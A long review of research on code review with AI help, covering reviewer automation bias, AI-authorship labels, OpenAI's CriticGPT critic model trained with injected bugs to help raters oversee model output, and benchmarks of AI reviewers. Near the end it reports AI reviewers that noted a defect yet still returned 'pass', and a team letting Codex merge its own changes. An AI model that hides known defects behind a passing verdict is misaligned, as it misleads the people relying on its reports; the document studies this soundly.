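One bug was a corner case in a shop's discount rules. The documentation specified a 10% discount for customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code gave it only to levels 3 and 4. When the file with this bug came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found the bug, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The odds of finding it were 2.75 times as high when the file came first, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 6.0.

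The other bug was a missing "break", the instruction that ends one case in a list of alternatives. Without it, the program calculated the shipping cost for the United Kingdom and then also applied the rule for all other countries, which doubled the cost. Participants found this bug 52% of the time when its file came first and 43% when it came last. That difference was not statistically significant.

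Fregnan and colleagues suggest that order mattered more for the corner case because finding it takes more thought. A reviewer has to compare the documentation with the code, whereas an experienced programmer can recognize a missing "break" as a familiar pattern. If so, reviewers are most likely to miss the hardest bugs when they appear in the last files. But the experiment does not establish that order affected the two bugs differently. The odds ratio for the missing "break" was 1.44, with an interval from about 0.7 to 3.1, so the true effect could be as large as the one for the corner case.

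People often misquote the size of the effect. The original paper reports 64% lower odds of finding the corner case when its file came last, which is equivalent to the odds ratio of 2.75. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) misreports this as a 64% higher likelihood of detecting bugs in the first file. Across both bugs, participants found 57% of those in the first file and 40% of those in the last, so a bug in the first file was about 43% more likely to be found.

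Participants had the first file on their screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. They may have become tired or bored, or the earlier files may have used up their working memory. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. Participants who had found one bug were about as likely as the others to find the second, which is some evidence against another explanation, that reviewers stop once they have found something. It is not conclusive, because careful reviewers should tend to find both bugs, which could hide a tendency to stop early.

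Most participants did not believe that order had affected them. After the researchers revealed the bugs, 73% said that the position of the corner case had made no difference to whether they found it, and 76% said the same of the missing "break". Developers in the experiment on earlier comments seem to have overestimated the comment's influence. Of the ten who saw the comment about one corner case and found the other, half said that the comment had influenced them extremely, although it had no clear effect on detection. Reviewers' own accounts are therefore poor evidence of what influenced them.

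The effect of file order in everyday work is harder to measure. Rahman and colleagues examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects and estimated the share of files with a bug that the review had missed. This share rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for those in thirtieth. The difference is small, and the measure is crude. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change it did so in a commit whose message contained a word such as "fix" or "error". More than half of all the files met that test, which suggests that it also includes a lot of routine work. The result is compatible with an order effect but adds little to the evidence from the experiment.

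### Code labelled as AI-generated

Reviewers' beliefs about the author may also influence their reviews. Someone who thinks an AI wrote the code might check it less carefully because they trust the tool, or more carefully because they do not.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested whether labelling code as AI-generated changes how people read it. The 32 participants were practitioners from 20 organisations. Each reviewed four Python files, which averaged 77 lines, and had up to ten minutes per file. Human programmers had written all the code before October 2021, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, CodeForgeAI. Seven passages carried the label for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code could not explain any difference in how people read these passages with and without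 the label.

An eye tracker recorded their fixations and saccades. A fixation is a pause of the eye on one spot, in this study for more than 200 milliseconds, and the total fixation time on a passage measures how long someone looked at it. A saccade is the jump from one fixation to the next. Short saccades suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming.

Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer. The difference was negligible for passages that took little time to read, but the label added about five seconds (33%) to a typical 15 on a six-line passage with nested conditions, and about 15 seconds (60%) on a 25-line passage. The length of the jumps hardly changed. Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly.

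That conclusion relies heavily on jump length as a measure of thoroughness. Someone who reads a passage in jumps of the same size but looks at it for 60% longer may have read it twice or thought harder about each line, which many people would call closer scrutiny. Khojah and colleagues themselves cite an earlier study in which reviewers who looked at buggy code for longer found more bugs. Counting the bugs that participants found would have helped to settle the matter, but the researchers chose not to score detection and told participants that their performance would not be assessed. The files contained injected issues only to make the task realistic. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the label helped anyone find a bug.

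The extra time may not be due only to the belief that an AI wrote the code. The label was highlighted on the screen and included the prompt said to have produced the passage. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt in their review, and some moved back and forth between it and the code to check that they matched. A highlighted prompt from a human colleague might have had a similar effect. The label also marked a place in the file, much as a review comment does. Since time was limited, participants may have spent less time on the rest of the file because they spent longer on the labelled passage. The researchers compared only the seven chosen passages, so their results do not show whether this happened.

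In interviews, 20 of the 32 participants said they judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. The other 12 changed what they looked for, but not all in the same way. One test manager expected AI to make fewer logical errors than people, and so paid more attention to code quality. One developer expected AI to make a wider range of mistakes than people, including ones that tests would miss, and so concentrated on the logic.

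Other research also gives little reason to think that reviewers relax when they know that AI wrote the code. In a laboratory study by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, 28 students were better at checking and repairing AI-generated code when they knew where it came from. They also used the editor's features for tracing code more often (4.6 times on average against 2.8), though that difference was not statistically significant. The experiment in which 385 developers accepted or rejected a proposed revision also varied whether the revision was labelled as human or AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on what they accepted, according to Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) in *Plausible Is Not Enough*.

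In a survey of 239 practitioners, Rahman, Alam and colleagues found that 65% reported less initial trust in AI-authored pull requests than in human ones, and 61% reported requiring more evidence before approving them. The eye-tracking results suggest that these stated intentions are at least partly reflected in how long reviewers spend on the code, but none of these studies has shown that labelled code gets through review with fewer bugs.

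### AI use and the author's seniority

A label could also affect how reviewers judge the code after reading it. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of disclosing AI use and showing the author's job title. In late 2025, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four pieces of code, producing 1,788 reviews. The supposed author of each piece was either a Level 1 Engineer (a junior grade) or a Principal Engineer (a senior one). The commit message, a short description of the change, stated whether the author had used AI to help generate the code. Every participant saw all four combinations of job title and AI use, randomly matched to the pieces of code.

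The participants rated the code's quality, readability and security, and then the author's competence. The AI disclosure had no detectable effect. Competence ratings were 0.03 standard deviations lower with the disclosure, with a 95% interval from 0.13 lower to 0.06 higher. The senior title raised competence ratings by 0.18 standard deviations and ratings of the code by 0.15. These effects are small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.18 means that a randomly chosen rating of a senior author would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a junior one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The AI disclosure did not change the effect of the title.

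The seniority result may be partly due to the authors' names. The researchers always called the two junior authors Reese and Skylar and the two senior authors Leslie and Pat, and engineers may associate Leslie and Pat with older and more experienced people. The AI result does not have this problem, because the researchers randomly chose which author at each grade had used AI.

Microsoft is also an unusual setting, since 98% of participants used AI to generate code themselves. Butler and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study at a large Chinese technology company, where engineers who had used AI received competence ratings 9% lower. That penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI, so familiarity with AI may explain the different result at Microsoft. Some participants may also have overlooked the disclosure, which was one sentence in the commit message.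 In optional written feedback, participants mentioned AI in 28 of 238 responses about code with the disclosure and in 7 of 236 about code without it, so at least some had noticed.

The experiment's main limitation as evidence on automation bias is that it measured participants' opinions of the code, not their ability to find bugs. Three of the four pieces of code contained injected bugs (two of these pieces came from the experiment on earlier comments), but the reported outcomes do not include how many bugs participants found. The closest measure of effort is the number of comments they wrote, and neither AI use nor seniority had a detectable effect on it. This is weak evidence that their scrutiny stayed the same, because a reviewer can write the same number of comments while searching more or less carefully. Still, the engineers rated the same code higher under a senior name without writing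 noticeably fewer comments on it, which suggests that a label can affect a reviewer's verdict without affecting their search.

### One comment compared with a full AI review

These experiments show that what reviewers find depends on where the code appears and on what kinds of bug they have in mind. They provide no evidence that an AI label by itself makes reviewers less careful. A single human comment did not detectably narrow reviewers' search, which seems to conflict with the experiment with 29 developers, where people commented on fewer distinct lines after seeing AI reviews.

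The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because neither result is precise. The previous section's possible losses, from 50% or 30% down to 14% of the issues that GPT-4 missed, correspond to odds ratios of about 0.16 and 0.38. The combined interval for the single human comment, 0.25 to 1.6, excludes the larger loss but not the smaller one, so both kinds of comment could narrow the search to a similar, moderate degree.

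If the difference is real, the number of comments is one likely reason. A single comment obviously leaves most of the reviewing undone, but GPT-4 reported nearly nine issues on average in programs of around a hundred lines, which a developer could easily mistake for a complete review. The shorter complete review did not seem to reduce the number of other issues developers found, which fits this explanation, though the evidence that GPT-4's review did reduce it was weak.

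The two experiments also gave participants different tasks. In the 2020 experiment, the earlier comment was somebody else's and participants still had to write their own review, whereas participants in the later experiment started from the AI's draft. Editing a draft takes time and encourages people to think about what is in it rather than what is missing. The 2020 participants were also told to look only for bugs, so they could not spend effort on the naming and documentation issues that made up much of GPT-4's output.

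The subject of the comments may also matter. The human comment helped most when it reminded reviewers of a type of bug they would not otherwise have looked for. Remarks about naming and missing documentation are unlikely to do that, because reviewers raise such points without prompting. An AI reviewer that reported an unusual kind of functional defect might help the person find others like it, including ones the tool had missed. Automation bias predicts the opposite, and a single AI review could produce both effects for different types of issue.

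The last candidate is the source of the comments. People may assume that a tool has checked every line, but that a colleague mentioned only what they happened to notice. The experiments on labels do not test this, because they attributed the code to an AI, not the review. Learning that an AI wrote the code gives reviewers a reason to look for mistakes, while learning that an AI reviewed it suggests that the code has already been checked. Cymek's inspection experiments hint that the source could matter, since inspecting after a robot reduced detection and inspecting after a human did not. But the robot and human results came from separate experiments, and the students had first seen the robot perform perfectly.

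An experiment could separate two of these explanations by giving reviewers either one comment or eight on the same code, attributed to either a colleague or an AI, and counting how many of the bugs the comments didn't mention each group found. If only the number of comments mattered, a team could reduce the problem by having its AI reviewer report fewer nitpicks. If the source mattered, even a short and accurate AI review could make people search less.

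## OpenAI's critic model and the contractors who used it

OpenAI published a more encouraging result in June 2024, five months before the preprint on the 29 developers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found that paid reviewers wrote more comprehensive reviews when they started from the comments of an AI model called CriticGPT. As in the later experiment, the AI's comments were there from the start, and reviewers could edit them, delete them or add their own.

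The reviewers were contractors paid to rate ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI used these ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. If the raters overlook a bug, training can reward code that contains it, so OpenAI wanted a critic that would help them notice more bugs. The contractors reviewed short pieces of Python that ChatGPT had written in answer to users' questions. Reviewers of pull requests often have to understand a repository or a change spread over several files, but these contractors did not.

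### How OpenAI trained the critic

A critique of code is easier to judge if you already know what is wrong with the code. OpenAI therefore had contractors put subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers. In one example, a function was supposed to return several separate empty lists. The altered version returned the same list repeatedly, so adding an item to one list added it to all of them. The contractors then wrote an explanation of each bug as if they had caught it in code review. They also ran an existing AI critic on the altered code and were supposed to keep only bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

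The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by language models and one that was their own explanation. They rated whether each critique caught the injected bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or an invented bug. They also ranked the critiques by overall quality. Contractors agreed with each other more about whether a critique had caught a particular bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

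The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly contractors would rank a critique. They then had the critic write many critiques, scored each with the reward model, and used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring critiques more likely. CriticGPT therefore learned to write critiques that contractors considered good, which meant catching the bug but also being accurate and concise.

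### Longer critiques find more and invent more

Reinforcement learning made the critic cautious. It invented fewer bugs but also missed more real ones, so the researchers added a search procedure that produces longer critiques. The procedure forces the critic to begin a comment by quoting, or "highlighting", a passage of the code. It samples four versions of the comment, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and forces the critic to highlight another passage in each. Four rounds of this produce 28 candidate critiques, four in the first round and eight in each of the others. The procedure then selects the candidate with the highest value of

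reward + *w* × (number of highlighted passages),

where *w* is a length weight that the researchers choose. Suppose that a critique with three highlights has a reward of 1.0 and one with five highlights has a reward of 0.7. If *w* is 0.1, the totals are 1.3 and 1.2, and the shorter critique wins. If *w* is 0.2, they are 1.6 and 1.7, and the longer one wins. McAleese and colleagues tried four weights, which gave CriticGPT an average of two, three, four or five highlights, and used four highlights as the standard setting.

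Longer critiques catch more bugs because each additional comment is another chance to find one, but more comments also mean more chances to be trivial or wrong, especially when the procedure forces the critic to comment on a passage that has nothing wrong with it. The researchers found that models which invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. They compare this to the trade-off between recall, the share of real bugs that are caught, and precision, the share of reported issues that are real.

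One of their published samples shows both sides of the trade-off. A user had asked for a function that opens files only if they are inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", so it would also have opened files in "/safedir2". CriticGPT caught this security hole. It also flagged the function for opening files only for reading, although the user had not asked to write to them. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it overstated the severity of other issues in the code.

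Nobody knows which critique length is best for training. To find out, OpenAI would have had to collect ratings at each length and train a model on each set, which the researchers considered too expensive. The best length for a human reader depends on how well they recognise invented bugs.

### What the contractors did with the comments

The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique, could run the code and look things up, and declined only 4% of tasks. Even so, unaided contractors caught far fewer of the injected bugs than CriticGPT did, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues give three reasons, in order of importance: the contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes lacked knowledge a task required (of a particular Python library, for example), and some of the bugs were very hard to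 spot.

When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they often left a comment unchanged or deleted one. They reworded comments less often and seldom added their own. The researchers chart the average number of each action per critique on a scale that ends at two, but they don't print the values.

Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. ChatGPT had made the bugs in this test by itself, and an earlier rater had caught them.

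| | Contractor alone | Contractor with CriticGPT | CriticGPT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Lowest | Higher | About the same as with a contractor |
| Nitpicks and invented bugs | Fewest | In between | Most |
| Preferred to a contractor working alone | – | 60.4% | 62.8% |

OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), summarizes the middle column by saying that people with CriticGPT outperformed those without it "60% of the time". If the help had made no difference, the figure would have been 50%. The paper gives a 69% confidence interval of 58.0% to 62.8%, or a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 65%, so the benefit is fairly well established but modest. There is no sign that adding a person to CriticGPT made its critiques more popular.

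The contractors did help by filtering the critic's comments. At the same rate of nitpicks and invented bugs, contractors using CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than CriticGPT alone produced at any of the lengths tested. Simply shortening the critic's list would not have matched their results, so the contractors must have been better than the reward model at choosing which comments to drop.

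Contractors using CriticGPT submitted more invented bugs than contractors working alone. This means they made commission errors, accepting some false claims that they would not have made themselves. OpenAI says that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing invented bugs, but does not give a rate.

The measure of comprehensiveness is also limited by its judges, who came from the same pool of contractors. They had a description of one known bug, but could not penalise a critique for missing a problem that nobody had noticed. Choosing bugs that a person had already caught makes this worse, because it leaves out the ones people find hardest.

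Two further tests looked at judgements instead of critiques, and their results suggest different conclusions. In one, OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. Part of this gap may arise because the contractors with critiques reviewed only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. If it had reported problems in only a quarter of the answers, 24% of that quarter would be 6% of the total, the same share that people found without it. Some contractors may also have accepted complaints that were wrong.

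In the other experiment, contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them. This experiment was the more demanding of the two because the correct answer did not depend on another contractor's opinion. McAleese and colleagues report that the critic could not spot the bugs in these programs, so the failure is evidence of a weak tool, not of people relying on it too much.

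### Why the two experiments can both be right

The contractors' reviews improved with CriticGPT, while the 29 developers found no more of the injected issues with GPT-4's review than without it. One explanation is that the contractors had more to gain. CriticGPT was much better at finding bugs than the contractors were, whereas GPT-4's review contained fewer of the injected issues than the median developer found alone. The developers also reviewed small, self-contained programs, while the contractors reviewed code on whatever ChatGPT's users had asked about, including code that used libraries the contractors did not know.

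A strong enough tool can hide a drop in the person's own searching, as the formula *rc* + (1 − *r*)*q* showed earlier. Suppose a tool finds 60% of the bugs (*r*) and an unaided person finds 30%. If the person keeps 95% of the tool's correct comments (*c*) but finds none of the bugs it missed (*q* = 0), the two together find 57%, nearly twice as many as the person alone. With a tool that finds only 42%, as GPT-4 did in the later experiment, the same behaviour would yield 40%, less than the developers found unaided. So the contractors' improvement is not evidence against automation bias.

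The contractors may have done little searching of their own. If they had kept all of CriticGPT's correct comments and found more bugs, their critiques should have been more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, but they were not. They may instead have found more bugs but deleted some correct comments. For example, if CriticGPT found 60% of the bugs and a contractor deleted a tenth of its correct comments, the contractor would have to find 15% of the bugs it missed to match its total. But contractors seldom added comments, so they probably did not find many more bugs. They might have missed the same bugs when working alone, though, and the published comparisons do not separate the bugs that CriticGPT caught from those it missed.

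The experiments also used different measures. Tufano and colleagues counted how many injected issues, mostly about maintainability, each developer found. McAleese and colleagues asked other people whether a critique had left out anything clear and severe. The second measure favors longer lists of problems, because a judge who sees four critiques side by side can notice when one raises a problem the others omit.

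In both experiments, people added few of the important issues that the AI had missed. The developers added nearly five issues each, but most were minor. The two groups differed more in what they removed. The developers kept more than 80% of GPT-4's comments, while the contractors often deleted CriticGPT's. Practice may explain this, since OpenAI drew the contractors from the same pool that rated critiques for nitpicks and invented bugs, whereas the developers had never used an automated reviewer. Such practice could teach people to reject bad comments without making them better at finding issues the comments miss.

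### OpenAI's later reviewer

CriticGPT belongs to the GPT-4 generation of models, and OpenAI has since replaced its approach. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its coding agent. They write that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice" because it was designed for simpler tasks. The Codex reviewer works on pull requests and can read the whole repository and run code. In OpenAI's evaluation, a GPT-5 model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it had these abilities. A better tool can thus improve both sides of CriticGPT's trade-off, although OpenAI still has to choose a balance for any given model.

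It chose precision, accepting "modestly reduced recall" so that developers would trust the reviewer and keep using it. Trębacz and colleagues reason that a comment is worth making only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm).

Suppose fixing a bug before the merge saves 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 15. The comment is then worth making if it has more than a one in three chance of being correct. A naming comment that would save five minutes is not worth making even if it is certainly right, because checking it takes 10. The formula is a good argument against nitpicks, but it treats each comment separately, so it leaves out any effect the whole review has on how hard the person searches.

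That effect could be important when the tool makes few comments. The Codex reviewer commented on only 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely by itself. A lack of comments is less reassuring when the tool's recall is lower, and OpenAI gave up some recall. If one pull request in ten has a serious bug, and a reviewer that never raises false alarms catches half of these bugs, about one in twenty of the pull requests it passes will have a serious bug.

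Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The figure was 53% for pull requests written by people and 46% for those written by Codex. These figures do not measure precision, because an author can ignore or put off a correct comment and can also accept a wrong one, which is easy to do when Codex will make the change. More than 80% of the reactions developers left on comments were positive, but developers who react may differ from those who do not.

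Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI warn about automation bias without using the term. They write that "over reliance is a serious risk" because teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee. They also report that fewer merged pull requests later needed bug fixes, and take this as a sign that the reviewer is reducing the number of defects that escape review. They give no figures, and the models that write the code were improving over the same period. In a talk that shares the paper's title, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz says people at OpenAI have already begun to rely on the reviewer to verify code. OpenAI tracks how many issues slip through, and she thinks the problem is not yet prominent.

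The talk also gives a reason to doubt that people can always filter comments well. Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, recalls times when she thought a comment on her own code was wrong and learned only after an hour of investigating that it was right. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the reviewer found comments hard to judge when they had not written the code. The contractors who filtered CriticGPT's comments were always judging code they had not written.

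None of these accounts compares what engineers find with and without the Codex reviewer, so OpenAI has not published a successor to the contractor experiment. Its more recent posts are about giving the tool more of the work. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes how teams can write down rules that only their experienced reviewers used to know, such as which message names other services depend on. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer found 98% of the violations it was supposed to report with the rules and 58.3% without them. The tests measured how well it applies rules it has been given, so they do not show how many unanticipated bugs it finds. Srikanth still calls the tool "an additional reviewer" alongside tests and required approvals.

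One team at OpenAI no longer requires a person to read the code. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes a product of about a million lines, all written by Codex. Three engineers began the project, and seven were working on it five months later. People may review its pull requests, but agents do almost all the reviewing, and Codex often merges its own changes. The team accepts some mistakes because they are easy to correct afterwards. Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible for a team that produced code more slowly, and cautions that Codex's ability to take a feature from prompt to merge depends heavily on how the team built that repository.

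## What AI reviewers find by themselves

People who search less because they have an AI reviewer depend more on what it finds. GPT-4 found 42% of the injected issues in the experiment with 29 developers, but AI reviewers have improved greatly since then. Researchers have tested newer tools without a human reviewer, which helps show whether the tools still favour minor issues.

### Copilot's code review in early 2025

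The best-known evidence on what AI reviewers find by themselves is now dated. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested GitHub's tool in early 2025, while it was still in public preview, on seven sets of deliberately vulnerable code containing hundreds of documented security flaws. These included SQL injection, where an attacker slips database commands into an input field, and cross-site scripting, where an attacker makes a website run hostile code in other people's browsers.

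Copilot wrote fewer than 20 comments in total, mostly about spelling and style, and identified no SQL injection or cross-site scripting. In WebGoat, a program built with common web flaws to teach security, it reviewed 1,011 of 1,019 files and left one comment, about a typo. It reviewed 878 files of the network tool Wireshark without commenting.

A thousand-file pull request is unusual, but Copilot also performed poorly on less code. In a short test case for SQL injection, it reviewed four of the nine files and commented only on spelling. GitHub's setup of the tool may have mattered more than the underlying model. The review feature skipped one configuration file as unsupported, but Copilot's chat feature found vulnerabilities in that file when the researchers asked about it.

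The comments were also less trivial than the summary suggests. Copilot's comments on a set of mobile apps included warnings that a missing value could crash the program and that a method returned a list before a network request had filled it. Amro and Alalfi classed the second comment as irrelevant to security, but it describes a functional defect. Their test is good evidence that Copilot missed security flaws in early 2025, but we can infer little from it about any reviewer in use today.

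### How CRBugBench collects its bugs

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* presents a much larger test of newer models. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source repositories and 800 from two very large proprietary repositories at one company. The researchers built it from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. Many earlier benchmarks instead compare an AI's comments with those that people wrote, so a correct finding that people missed counts against the AI.

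In half of the open-source tasks, a human reviewer pointed out the bug and the author fixed it before the merge. In the other half, the bug got through review and somebody reported and fixed it later. To find the pull request that introduced such a bug, the researchers looked up which earlier change had last touched the lines that the fix changed or deleted. That change might only have tidied the lines, so they had an AI model check whether it had introduced the bug. They inspected 40 of the collected bugs by hand and judged 37 valid.

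The agent under test receives the pull request's title and description, and the repository as it stood at the time, with all later history deleted. Nobody tells it that there is a bug. It lists its findings, ranked by severity, and three AI models vote on whether each finding matches the known bug. The main measure is recall within the top five, the share of tasks in which at least one of the first five findings matches.

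### More bugs found, in longer lists

By this measure, the best agent's recall on the open-source tasks rose from 47.7% in February 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to 71.9% in July, with Claude Opus 5. A review by Opus 5 cost about three dollars and took about ten minutes.

| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs people caught before the merge: top finding matches | 45.4% | 45.6% | 48.3% |
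| Bugs people caught before the merge: one of top five matches | 59.1% | 70.0% | 79.6% |
| Bugs people found after the merge: top finding matches | 27.0% | 32.0% | 36.2% |
| Bugs people found after the merge: one of top five matches | 36.4% | 46.6% | 64.2% |
| Findings per review (mean) | 2.3 | 2.8 | 6.3 |

Most of the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 came from findings below the first. Averaged over both kinds of bug, the top finding matched 36% of the time for Opus 4.6 and 42% for Opus 5, a gain of six points, compared with 24 for the top five. Opus 4.6 rarely reported five findings, but list length doesn't fully explain the gain. When the researchers prompted Opus 4.8 to report more, its lists grew to 4.7 findings on average and its recall rose from 58.3% to 64.1%, still well below that of Opus 5.

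A human reviewer has to check those extra findings, and CRBugBench does not measure how many are wrong. It scores only whether a finding matches the one known bug. The other five or so findings in a typical Opus 5 review could be unnoticed bugs, nitpicks or false alarms.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, November 2026) also traced known bugs back to the pull requests that introduced them, but its best systems detected only about a third, well below the 71.9%. Its strongest models, GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, were from an earlier generation than Opus 5, and all its bugs had survived human review. The two benchmarks agree closely where they overlap. GPT-5-mini found 33.4% of CRBugBench's bugs that had survived human review, and 33.7% of the bugs in *CR-Bench-v2* when it could revise its own review.

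A model may also be able to find an issue that it didn't comment on. Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, asked a model to review 1,438 Go code changes. Asking for only the most important issue produced a comment that led to exactly the revision people had made in 17.15% of cases. Asking for every issue produced at least one such comment in 21.83% of cases, with an average of about three comments per change. When asked for only one issue, the model had left out some that mattered to people because it ranked others higher.

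### Which bugs agents find and miss

The agents in CRBugBench were better at finding severe bugs. After adjusting for the size of the change and other differences, the odds of finding a severe bug were 1.9 times the odds of finding a less severe one. At that ratio, an agent that finds 60% of less severe bugs would find 74% of comparable severe ones. Pereira and colleagues found the same tendency in their two strongest models, including GPT-5.2, which detected 46% of high-severity defects and 27% of medium ones. Their two weaker models showed no clear difference.

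This may be partly because the standard prompt in CRBugBench encouraged agents to report only important findings. The researchers also removed style and naming comments when they collected the bugs. The benchmark therefore shows that agents are better at finding severe bugs than mild ones, but not what most of the agents' comments are about.

Agents were also better at finding bugs visible in the diff. Their odds of finding one were 2.6 times those for bugs that required knowledge of other files, the project or the running program. They had more difficulty with large changes and with changes that mixed different kinds of files. Their odds of finding a bug were about half as high in pull requests that fixed an earlier bug as in those that added a feature. The researchers suspect that agents concentrate on checking the fix and overlook new faults that it introduces.

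On the proprietary repositories, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of their bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source tasks, but this difference accounted for only about a fifth of the drop. Some of the rest may have occurred because the models lacked specialised knowledge. The models may also have seen the open-source code, and perhaps the fixes, during training, which would inflate the open-source results. A team with a large private codebase should therefore not expect 71.9%.

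Across six leading models, agents inspected the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs, reported something about that file in 80.2%, and identified the bug in 56.2%. As with the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot, a record of what an AI reviewer opened is weak evidence of what it checked. Only about 8% of the agents' steps involved running the code. In one case, Opus 5 installed the necessary development tools, ran the code, and showed that a required file was missing from the finished program.

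### Whether comments still lean towards minor issues

At least one widely used tool seems to have moved away from minor issues by 2025. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, on open-source pull requests up to September 2025. About 43% concerned functional defects, and that share was growing. In the studies of human reviewers by Mäntylä and Lassenius and by Beller and colleagues, the share was only about a quarter. The comparison is rough because Lin and colleagues included only comments that had received a reply, and developers may be more likely to answer a claim about a bug than a remark about a name.

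Newer models can concentrate mostly on functional defects when instructed to. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 code changes in November 2026. In the reviews that rejected a change, 260 of 293 findings were claims of a functional defect and nine concerned maintainability. The models had been instructed to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, so the result reflects the instructions as well as the models. Still, it shows that current AI reviewers do not inevitably lean towards naming and documentation.

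*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), an industrial paper that proposes a more selective reviewer, says that existing tools still report too much about style and best practice and too little about correctness and security. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 54% of the developers surveyed said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. Developers can report only the misses they noticed, and those who rely on the AI will notice fewer.

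These findings are compatible because a tool can find most severe bugs but bury them among minor comments, or make generally sensible comments but miss nearly every bug. In the test by Pereira and colleagues, Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, detected only 8.1% of the known defects, although AI judges considered 78% of its comments useful. Someone who judged the tool by whether its comments were worth reading would come to trust it without learning how much it missed.

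### False alarms

Published false-alarm rates are hard to compare because some are based on wrong comments and others on correct code changes that the AI rejected. Shen, Zhang and Wang measured rejections. They used 90 attempts by coding agents to fix problems in Django, a web framework. All 90 changes had passed the original tests, but the researchers checked them against stricter tests and rules and classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. They then ran each model at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering.

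Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the three models, rejected two of the 35 correct changes (6%) at every effort level. With so few changes, the 95% interval is about 2% to 19%. The highest rejection rate for correct changes was 20%, from the small model Haiku 5.5 at medium effort. All three models accepted wrong changes far more often than they rejected correct ones. Opus accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, and Haiku accepted 78% at low effort.

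Even a 6% false-alarm rate can produce many unjustified rejections when most code is correct. Stricter tests reject about 17% of the Django changes that pass the original tests. Suppose a similar share of 1,000 changes, 167, are wrong. At its medium-effort rates, Opus would reject 88 of the wrong changes and 48 of the correct ones, so about a third of its rejections would be unjustified. Of the 864 changes it accepted, 79 would be wrong, or 9%, compared with 17% before the review. A change's author therefore still has good reason to check whether a rejection is right, and an acceptance is only modestly reassuring.

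Of the 27 unjustified rejections across all models and settings, 18 pointed to a real defect that Django's official fix shares, and only one described a defect that does not occur. Claude models made these classifications, and no human checked them. If they are right, false alarms have changed since CriticGPT, which often invented bugs. A person can dismiss an invented bug by running the code, but has to know the project's goals to decide whether a patch should also fix a real flaw.

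In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, the model described the defect in its feedback but still accepted the change. It may have judged, perhaps correctly, that the request did not require the missing behaviour. An AI model that classified the requests found that only six of the 55 wrong changes clearly failed something the request required, and Opus at medium or high effort accepted one of those six. But a person who reads only the word "pass" would not learn of the defect.

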